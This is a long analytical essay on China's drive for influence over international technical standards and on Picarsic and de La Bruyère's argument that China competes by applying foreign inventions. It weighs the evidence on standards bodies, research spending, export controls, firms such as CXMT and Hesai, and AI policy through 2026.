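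Doshi and colleagues' clearest example was the phrase "cyber great power". Since 2014 it had appeared in the title of almost every major speech Xi Jinping gave to a domestic audience on telecommunications and network strategy, but rarely in messages for foreigners. Abroad, the Chinese government and companies spoke of free markets, openness and interdependence, which implied that other countries should treat Huawei like any private company. Doshi and colleagues found that at home, officials, companies and scholars stressed the limits of free markets and the danger of relying on foreign technology. Some suggested that commercial networks could be used to project power and international standards to entrench it.

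This is better evidence of intent than the 2020 work plan, because it covers several years and many speakers. It also gives foreign governments a reason to discount assurances from Beijing. But officials may also exaggerate to a domestic audience, to motivate companies or win funding, so the harsher message is not necessarily the accurate one. Neither message is evidence of how often Chinese engineers get their way in a committee.

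### The case against alarm

Naomi Wilson made the most direct reply in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations. She argued that American officials had been taken in by Chinese propaganda. She wrote that companies choose which standards to use and change them as technology develops, while experts accept proposals by consensus and discard weak ones. China therefore could not, in her view, "swindle the world's best engineers" into adopting inferior technology and then do it again with every technological change.

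She also thought policymakers had confused the number of Chinese proposals with influence. The Chinese government paid companies by the number of proposals they submitted, which encouraged them to submit poor ones, though she acknowledged that some were very good. She described Made in China 2025 as more of a "pre-game motivational speech" than a directive, and wrote that China Standards 2035 also set benchmarks for success. She wanted Washington to spend more on research and technical education.

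Wilson was a policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for more than 70 technology companies. Her post also criticised the tariffs on $370 billion of Chinese goods, which cost those companies money, so she had a professional reason to play down the threat. Not all business groups agreed with her. In a report covered by SCMP, Joerg Wuttke, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, said Europe had been complacent about standards and needed to "wake up".

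Later evidence supports Wilson on the quality of proposals. Standards experts told Kennedy that Chinese participants sometimes split one proposal into several to raise their count. One expert had seen them submit AI-written drafts that cited nonexistent publications. When other participants pointed this out, the Chinese side used an AI model to write the reply. Kennedy's sources were anonymous and included Western competitors, but they also said committees routinely dismissed such proposals.

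Volume can still bring influence. According to figures Kennedy reproduces for 2009 to 2012, 3GPP accepted 6,891 of Ericsson's 13,849 contributions (about half) and 4,582 of Huawei's 11,837 (39 percent). Despite its lower success rate, Huawei had more contributions accepted than any other contributor except Ericsson.

Wilson's point that standards are voluntary is true but incomplete. Once operators have built 5G networks, a phone maker cannot reasonably choose a different standard. The World Trade Organization also treats ISO standards as references, and Seaman notes that this helps them spread.

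Beijing can also promote its standards without winning a vote. Bowen described Chinese plans to write standards into diplomatic and business agreements under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. He cited the railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, which a Chinese company built to Chinese standards with 90 percent of the money from China. Such a railway may need compatible parts for decades, even if a standards committee chooses a different standard.

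There is also evidence of pressure inside the committees. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Washington think tank, took seriously reports that Chinese participants had been pushed to vote for Huawei's proposals, but considered how common such incidents were, and whether standards bodies could deal with them, open questions. Kennedy found clear evidence that Chinese organisations coordinate, usually over who should lead a committee and occasionally over the technology itself.

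Chinese companies do not always agree on which standards to support. Some backed AVS, a Chinese standard for compressing audio and video, while many device makers preferred standards developed mainly in the United States and Europe. Device makers want to sell the same product everywhere and pay little for licences, so they may have little reason to support a national champion that wants to charge high fees.

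### The strategy Beijing published

The Communist Party and the government released the National Standardization Development Outline in October 2021. According to The Diplomat, it was the first official document to set out China's ambitions for standards over the coming decade. Picarsic and de La Bruyère were therefore right to expect a national strategy, although it came about a year later than expected and under another name.

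The outline's exact relationship to China Standards 2035 is less clear. KAN, a German organisation that represents workplace-safety interests in standards work, reported in its 2021 article *China* that the research group had published no final report, but that the government was said to be discussing an unpublished paper as the basis for a strategy. Kennedy uses the name "Standards 2035" for the outline. The research probably contributed to the outline, but readers cannot check how closely the government followed the researchers' advice.

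The outline linked standards to China's international influence, as the two had predicted, but it emphasized compatibility with the rest of the world more than the talk of power "up for grabs" would suggest. *National Standardization Development Outline*, CSET's English translation, gives the goal for 2035 as an "internationally compatible" system that is "market-driven and government-guided".

The outline also gave industry a larger role. Reforms that began in 2014 had let organisations outside the government create "association standards", similar to the voluntary standards common in the United States and Europe. The Carnegie Endowment saw the outline as a small step further in that direction, within a system where the state still had far more control than in the West. Seaman found that applications for association standards had soared partly because companies received money for applying,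 even if nobody adopted the standard. The Carnegie Endowment also warned that China could set standards too early in fast-moving fields and lock its companies into technology that soon became outdated.

The outline's best-known target was 85 percent alignment between Chinese and international standards. The Carnegie Endowment called the outline's approach to international alignment a "double-edged sword". China can raise the figure by adopting standards that others wrote, which makes business easier for foreign companies, or by persuading international bodies to adopt Chinese designs. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes a policy of moving standards in both directions, so the target alone does not show which side is adapting.

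Kennedy concluded that China was far short of the 85 percent target as of 2024. In 2023, the last year in his table, China issued or revised 2,902 national standards, of which 999, about a third, adopted international ones. But the share depends heavily on what is counted. Before the outline appeared, Seaman reported that China officially claimed to have adopted 79 percent of the standards from ISO and its sister body for electrical technology. His interviewees said many of these had been altered, and he estimated that effective adoption was roughly 50 percent. Beijing could therefore announce that it had met the target while foreign companies still faced different rules in China.

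### China's position in 2025 and 2026

China's presence in standards bodies has grown enormously, as Kennedy's figures show. An ISO secretariat is the national organisation that administers a committee's work.

| | China, 2008 | China, 2025 | United States, 2008 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ISO technical committees joined | 695 | 780 | 620 | 566 |
| ISO secretariats held | 23 | 91 | 127 | 91 |
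| ITU members | 14 | 139 | 148 | 119 |

Chinese organisations held 19 leadership posts at 3GPP in late 2025, compared with 13 for European companies and 12 for American ones. A study of 5G patents and contributions up to September 2024 ranked Huawei first and Qualcomm, the American chip designer, second. Qualcomm disputes what such rankings mean, saying it invented more of the core technology and has signed far more 5G licences than any other contributor. Qualcomm has an interest in that argument, but licences are a useful check because they show what other companies have agreed to pay for.

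China's gains at the ITU matter less than they seem to. Several important Western companies, frustrated by the number of Chinese proposals and by weak rules, left in 2020 and 2021 and stopped using ITU standards in their products. In 2024 Chinese representatives held 14 of 54 chair and co-chair positions in the ITU's telecommunications arm, but only 2 of 28 chairs in its radio arm. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) warned that China wanted to host the ITU's next world radio conference and use it to build alliances. Hosting would give China visibility and contacts, but no extra votes.

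The worst fears about China's influence on technical standards have not come true. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) reports that many observers had seen "New IP", Huawei's proposal to the ITU for a new core internet protocol, as proof that Beijing wanted to build authoritarian values into the internet. As of late 2025, however, Kennedy could not find a case in which China had dominated an entire international standard at the expense of Western companies or norms. This is strong evidence against a takeover, but it is compatible with a more modest version of Picarsic and de La Bruyère's argument, in which Chinese companies win a growing share of the patents and leadership posts.

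Kennedy thinks American attempts to isolate Huawei did more damage. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, and American engineers feared that discussing technology with Huawei in committee meetings could break the law. Some took part less, which reduced American influence. Washington did not relax the rules enough until 2022 and 2024. Meanwhile, Huawei began developing NearLink, a wireless technology that could replace Bluetooth and possibly Wi-Fi. China is preparing a national standard for it, and Chinese representatives have put it on the ITU's agenda. NearLink could still fail as WAPI did, since most of the world's devices already use Bluetooth.

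A newer case is SC 42, the main international committee for artificial intelligence standards, which covers subjects such as risk management, bias and transparency. Its chair, Wael William Diab, works for Futurewei, Huawei's North American research arm, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. People in the industry told Kennedy that the committee worked well. So a Huawei employee can hold an important post without controlling the result, at least where other members enforce the rules.

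China is also writing AI standards at home. The developments ANSI listed in 2026 include seven Chinese documents on how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, should connect with one another. China classes them as "guiding technical documents", which rank below its recommended national standards. These designs would shape AI agents elsewhere only if foreign companies adopted them or Chinese engineers got an international committee to approve them.

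## Technology competition as a race to apply inventions, from 2023

In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Commanding Heights*, a July 2023 statement for the House select committee on China, Picarsic and de La Bruyère described technology competition with China as a race to put inventions to use. They argued that Washington had misread this competition because American officials tended to picture a race to invent. Beijing, they wrote, gets technology from abroad and tries to apply it first and on the largest scale. American spending on basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind, might therefore help China.

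The hearing record, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commanding Heights* (2023), lists the statement with six others under "Additional Written Testimony". Picarsic did not appear before the committee. The three sworn witnesses were the venture investor Josh Wolfe, the former counter-intelligence chief William Evanina and Lindsay Gorman, who studies technology at the German Marshall Fund.

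### Who pays for invention

The argument is that licensing or copying an invention costs less than producing one, because most research fails and whoever funds it pays for the failures too. If American funders spend $1 billion on ten ideas and one works, a Chinese company that licenses or copies that idea for $50 million can put the rest of its money into factories. Picarsic and de La Bruyère thought China had the advantages that matter at this stage: cheap labour, regulators willing to overlook pollution and unsafe workplaces, and a home market so large that foreign companies bring their technology to it.

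Picarsic and de La Bruyère argued that China had relied on foreign technology for 40 years and might never stop, whereas many Western analysts expected it to copy only until it could invent for itself. They quoted a 2011 article by the scholar Qiao Haishu (whom they call "Qiaohai Shu"), who thought China could not catch up with the West in innovation and had a better chance of succeeding in applying technology. They also counted 677 international research projects that China's science ministry launched between 2001 and 2005, with investment of about $1.2 billion. But Qiao was writing about the Internet of Things, 12 years before the hearing, and a count of joint projects does not show which side learned more from them.

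The wind-turbine maker Goldwind, described in Force Distance Times' *How China innovates*, is a better illustration. The German company Vensys had designed a simpler turbine without a gearbox but struggled to manufacture and sell it. Goldwind licensed the technology in 2003, built a supply chain for it and bought 70 percent of Vensys in 2008. Goldwind is now the world's largest turbine supplier. The purchase was legal, and turning German standards into working factory tools took a lot of original engineering. The newsletter, which names no author, calls the idea that China can't innovate a "tired trope" and describes Beijing as expanding basic research too.

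At the hearing, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared American research to a bucket with holes in the bottom. According to the transcript, he wanted to plug the holes with export controls, research security and limits on outbound capital. Wolfe asked for more long-term science funding and said none of his firm's companies would exist without decades of foundational work. Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted Washington to combine tighter defences with support for private industry, and did not propose cutting research budgets.

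Their warning is hard to turn into a research policy. Scientists publish most basic research, so export controls cannot keep it in the country that funds it. That country still gains trained scientists and companies that develop near the laboratories. Witnesses at a 2026 Senate hearing warned instead that proposed cuts to federal research could let China gain ground, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

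### The research-spending figures

The statement's main statistic is that China spends only about 10 percent of its research and development money on basic research. According to the statement, that share has been largely constant for 20 years, while other developed economies spend "upwards of 70 percent" on basic research "in particular fields". The two figures are not comparable, because the first covers a whole country and the second covers unnamed fields that could be unusually academic.

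In a footnote, de La Bruyère and Picarsic (2023) conceded that Chinese and American definitions do not match, and gave a different American figure. In 2018, slightly over half of federal research and development money went to basic and applied research, and 47 percent went to development. This is still a poor comparison because it leaves out American companies, which do most of the country's development work.

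National totals give a fairer picture. Both governments divide them into basic research, applied research and experimental development. In 2021, basic research made up 6.5 percent of research and development spending in China, according to its statistics bureau, and about 15 percent in the United States, according to the National Science Foundation. Development took 82 percent in China and about two-thirds in the United States. Picarsic and de La Bruyère were right that China leans further towards application, and their 10 percent figure for China's basic research was too high. But the American share for basic research is a little over twice China's, not seven times, and the United States also spends most of its money on development.

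Basic research rose from about 4.7 percent of China's research spending in 2013 to 6.8 percent in 2023, according to the statistics bureau. Total research spending nearly tripled over the same decade, so spending on basic research roughly quadrupled, from about 56 billion yuan to 226 billion.

Picarsic and de La Bruyère also cited China's national science prizes. The science ministry gave about 200 a year between 2000 and 2020. The vast majority went to work resembling experimental development, and the fewest to basic research. Picarsic and de La Bruyère took this as a sign of where prestige lies in Chinese science. It may be, but the number of prizes in each category also depends on the rules of the competition, and a government could give fewer prizes in a field it holds in higher regard.

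Research results fit their thesis less well. Gorman told the same hearing that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which compares countries by their high-impact research papers, ranked China first in 37 of 44 technologies. According to PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Ambition*, the institute's March 2026 update ranked China first in 69 of 74, compared with 3 of 64 in 2003–2007. Copan (2026), a former director of the US standards agency NIST, told senators that China also led in patents. Papers and patents are imperfect measures, since neither has to lead to anything useful. Still, China's large share of the most cited papers indicates that it does not merely wait for foreign discoveries.

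Applying inventions can lead to new ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) finds that key innovations often happen on the factory floor and that advances in one industry speed up advances in the next. These findings support Picarsic and de La Bruyère's concern about Chinese manufacturing but undermine their expectation that China would keep depending on other countries' ideas.

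They also wrote that Chinese planners assume foreign technology is easy to acquire, but experience has varied. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* found that China missed its goals where a few strong foreign companies tightly controlled specialised intellectual property, with mixed results in aviation, new materials and integrated circuits. China did much better elsewhere. Firms based there accounted for nearly a quarter of global export growth in the plan's ten sectors between 2015 and 2023.

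### Little giants and foreign dependence

The statement referred readers to *Little Giants, Single Champions*, a March 2023 study from Force Distance Times of how Beijing chooses companies to support. Acquisition Talk's *Emily de la Bruyere on China* (2022) credits de La Bruyère with bringing together the contributors to Force Distance Times. But the statement's citation lists no author for the study, so it should not count as Picarsic's own work.

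"Little giants" are small, specialised manufacturers that the government hopes will master a technology or a link in a supply chain. "Single champions" already rank among the world's top three in their market. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *A New Report Looks Inside Chinese Industrial Policy* retells two of the cases. GRIPM, a single champion, makes copper-based powders for 3D-printing aerospace parts and has almost 38 percent of the world market, partly because it bought a British producer in 2015. ComNav, a little giant, makes chips and circuit boards for satellite navigation. Its founder noticed that a Chinese receiver maker was buying expensive parts from foreign suppliers such as America's Trimble, and ComNav won the business with a cheaper version.

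ComNav's story matches almost exactly what Picarsic and de La Bruyère mean by competing through application. But start-ups in any country often undercut an expensive supplier, so the government's contribution is harder to isolate. By late 2025 there were more than 17,600 little giants, according to the South China Morning Post's *How foreign investors should view China's 'little giants' scheme*. They made up 3.5 percent of small and medium-sized industrial companies but earned 13.7 percent of the profits. Officials may have helped them succeed or picked companies that were already doing well.

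*The price of dependency*, a June 2023 paper by Picarsic and de La Bruyère for the Hinrich Foundation, considered the combined effect of such companies. It applied their earlier argument about lopsided dependence to "de-risking", the new Western policy of reducing the most dangerous dependencies without ending trade. They thought Western policymakers underestimated how much commerce would have to change, and that many Western businesses remained too attached to the Chinese market to try. In their July statement, they traced "Two Markets, Two Resources", the principle they see behind Beijing's approach, to a 1981 resolution of China's legislature.

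Trade has since moved in the direction they feared. Fan (2026) noted in *How 'little giants' help China defend its manufacturing dominance* that China's trade surplus reached a record $1.19 trillion in 2025, and Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* concluded that state intervention was increasing foreign dependence on Chinese supply chains. But China also depends on other countries, because a surplus that large requires foreign customers. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, described the truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025 as resting on mutual vulnerability.

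### CXMT and restrictions on whole sectors

Picarsic and de La Bruyère wanted export controls to cover whole fields of technology. They compared existing restrictions on named companies to "whack-a-mole", because Beijing supports so many companies that another can replace any that Washington blocks.

Their main example was CXMT, one of the chipmakers in Horizon Advisory's risk monitor. In 2016 the city of Hefei (which they call a province) started the "506 Project" to create a Chinese producer of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The project had about 54 billion yuan of local money, backing from a national chip fund and expertise from leaders of SMIC, a state-owned chipmaker. It became CXMT in 2018 and began mass production a year later. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 but left CXMT off, even though CXMT dealt with Huawei, Hikvision and other companies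 with military or police customers.

CXMT does show how a state-backed company can grow while officials concentrate on better-known names. It is a weaker example of one company replacing another, because SMIC mainly makes processors and other logic chips to order, while CXMT makes memory. Washington had also started to do what the two recommended. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted American tools for any Chinese factory making DRAM above a set technical level, whether or not its owner was on a list. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips use, and again left CXMT off the Entity List. The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies the following month.

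Picarsic and de La Bruyère proposed using China's own plans and investment priorities to decide which sectors a rule should cover. This has the advantage of targeting what Beijing cares about most. But Rhodium found that Chinese industrial strategy now extends to almost every major sector, so officials who followed the proposal closely would restrict most advanced trade. They would still need their own test of military importance, which Picarsic had included in his 2021 answer to the same question.

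Broad controls cost American companies sales, including harmless ones, that help pay for the next generation of products. Restricting only named buyers does less damage because suppliers can still sell to everyone else. Allied governments may also resist broad controls. Japan and the Netherlands make some of the most important chipmaking machines, and if they keep selling what Washington bans, American companies lose the business and China still gets the equipment. Both countries adopted their own controls in 2023, months after the American rules. Picarsic and de La Bruyère recognised the need for allied support but did not explain how to win it for much wider restrictions.

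The most serious objection to controls is that they speed up Chinese substitution. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk production on a local one. Once controls block that purchase, the local toolmaker gains a customer and the experience it needs to improve. Wessner cited a March 2026 study he co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in whose title China's drive to localise chipmaking "gains impetus" from allied controls. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 12, 2025* (2025) notes that Beijing has worked to build its own chip industry since 2014 and will very likely continue whatever Washington sells. Both can be true, since controls can strengthen an existing policy while making its early years slower and more expensive.

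American policy on AI chips has since moved back and forth. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration imposed increasingly strict limits, culminating in a global licensing framework in January 2025, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls the AI diffusion rule. The second Trump administration dropped the framework that May. Reports emerged in August of a deal to license some Nvidia and AMD sales to China, and on 8 December Trump announced that he would allow exports of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule providing for case-by-case review.

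Beijing's response does not fit the application-race thesis well. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, and in November, according to summaries on the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Artificial intelligence* page, China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Beijing accepted worse chips for a time to build its own industry, whereas a government content to rely on foreign technology would have taken the foreign ones.

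### Hesai's listing in New York

The statement's example from the capital markets was Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar sensors for self-driving cars. Hesai sold shares in New York in February 2023, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the underwriters. That month the House select committee held its first public hearing, on the Communist Party's threat to America. Picarsic and de La Bruyère linked Hesai to military-civil fusion and thought the contrast between the two events showed that Wall Street had absorbed little of Washington's concerns.

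This is a better example than the index fund Picarsic described in 2021, because Hesai was issuing new shares and investors' money went to the company. He and de La Bruyère wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to make Chinese companies disclose in detail their ties to the state, the military and the surveillance system when they raise money in the United States. Hesai had already disclosed the danger that China's law against foreign sanctions posed to it, and they found that its prospectus was the only document in the commission's database to mention that risk.

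Disclosure would help investors who care about such ties and would give officials better evidence. It would not stop investors from reading the warning and buying anyway. A company could also face conflicting legal requirements if American rules required details that Chinese law treated as secret.

They also returned to a question that Picarsic had left open in 2021, how to reverse the burden of proof. They proposed a presumption of risk for any fund or company seeking money from sources linked to the Communist Party, unless it verified that those sources did not support China's military modernisation. The principle is workable for an American venture fund, though it would be difficult to prove that none of a Chinese investor's other activities supported that modernisation.

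The Pentagon put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024. Hesai sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge upheld the designation, a better result for the government than in the Xiaomi case. Hesai kept growing despite the listing. It sold shares in Hong Kong that September, and according to TechInsights' *Automotive Lidar Market Consolidates on China* (2026), Hesai, RoboSense and Huawei were together on track for 83 percent of the world's high-resolution automotive lidar units in 2025. TechInsights credits strong Chinese demand for driver-assistance systems, low costs and economies of scale. Lidar may be the best support for Picarsic and de La Bruyère's argument that the company with the largest market can beat the one that had the technology first.

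### What Picarsic has said about AI

In the 2023 statement, AI appears only as one of several sectors in which the government should limit American investment. Picarsic and de La Bruyère applied the same thesis to AI in *China Could Win AI Fight*, an October 2025 article in the Daily Caller. They wrote that China's aim was to spread its technology so cheaply and widely that the rest of the world would build on it, rather than to build the best AI. They called the contest "a fight, where size matters", and not a race.

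They described how Chinese AI might spread from one market to the next. ByteDance was already strong in AI-driven social media, Shein and Temu in shopping, and other Chinese companies in drones and industrial robots. People would come to use Chinese AI platforms for everything from software to manufacturing, and those platforms would favour Chinese applications. Beijing could then influence how social media feeds rank information and how surveillance systems identify risk. They predicted that it would "govern the perceptions and behaviors of people, markets, and states".

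The prediction goes well beyond the evidence. Owning a popular shopping app does not give a company control of factory software, and the article does not explain why customers would not switch or governments would not regulate as the danger became obvious. A large market share can also bring little power. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that China made about 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. That was only 12,800 machines, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, and the founder of a leading Chinese maker said humanoids in factories were half as efficient as people.

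Their advice also changed. In 2023 they wanted broader export controls, but in 2025 they wrote that Beijing obtains advanced technology however hard Washington tries to protect it, so the priority should be "defending the domestic market, not technology". Inside that protected market, American companies would make their technology open source for others to use and build on. Their FDD colleagues Craig Singleton, Jack Burnham and Miles Kershner disagreed about controls, and had published *Why Export Controls Work* a month earlier.

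The open-source proposal is in tension with the rest of their work. If China wins by taking foreign inventions and applying them more cheaply, free American models would make those inventions easier to acquire. Picarsic and de La Bruyère could reply that China gets the technology anyway, and that open models would at least attract users and developers to American systems. Releasing the models is a reasonable risk if secrecy gains only a few weeks, but a poor one if controls and secrecy keep the United States a year ahead in something with military uses.

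The thesis fits recent Chinese models only in part, because it accounts for their developers' fast imitation and wide distribution but not for their inventions. Picarsic and de La Bruyère cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, as proof that OpenAI's strategy of inventing first would fail. In January 2026, MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker recorded Alibaba adding shopping to its Qwen app, a practical use of the kind they expected. But the tracker also noted a new model architecture from DeepSeek, which took original work to design. A US government evaluation in September 2025 found DeepSeek behind the top American models. Chinese developers were still some months behind in late 2026, although they made the best models that anyone could download and run.

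In December 2025, Picarsic urged Microsoft to choose between the United States and China in *The US-China Crossroads*, an article he wrote alone for Townhall. He expected the company to argue that it needed customers everywhere to pay for the investment required to win the AI race. He answered that the point of winning "should be to strengthen U.S. prosperity, values, and national security", and that embracing the Chinese market defeats this purpose. He also predicted that China's rules on data would soon make the two markets "fundamentally incompatible".

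His strongest evidence concerned security. ProPublica had revealed that engineers in China worked on Pentagon computer systems under the supervision of Microsoft's "digital escorts", an arrangement that the Pentagon later condemned. His claim that Microsoft's Chinese cloud service had allowed state-linked entities to use advanced American AI models is less certain. Horizon Advisory's *Microsoft in China* names two such entities, INESA and Beyondsoft. Its introduction treats their access to OpenAI's models as a fact, but its summary says only that Microsoft "may have enabled" it.

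Picarsic also wrote that Microsoft had "stayed put" after rumours in 2023 that its Asian research laboratory would move to Vancouver. His account leaves out a partial retreat in 2024, when the company offered to relocate 700 to 800 of its China-based cloud and AI employees, as GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?* reported. The employees could choose to stay.
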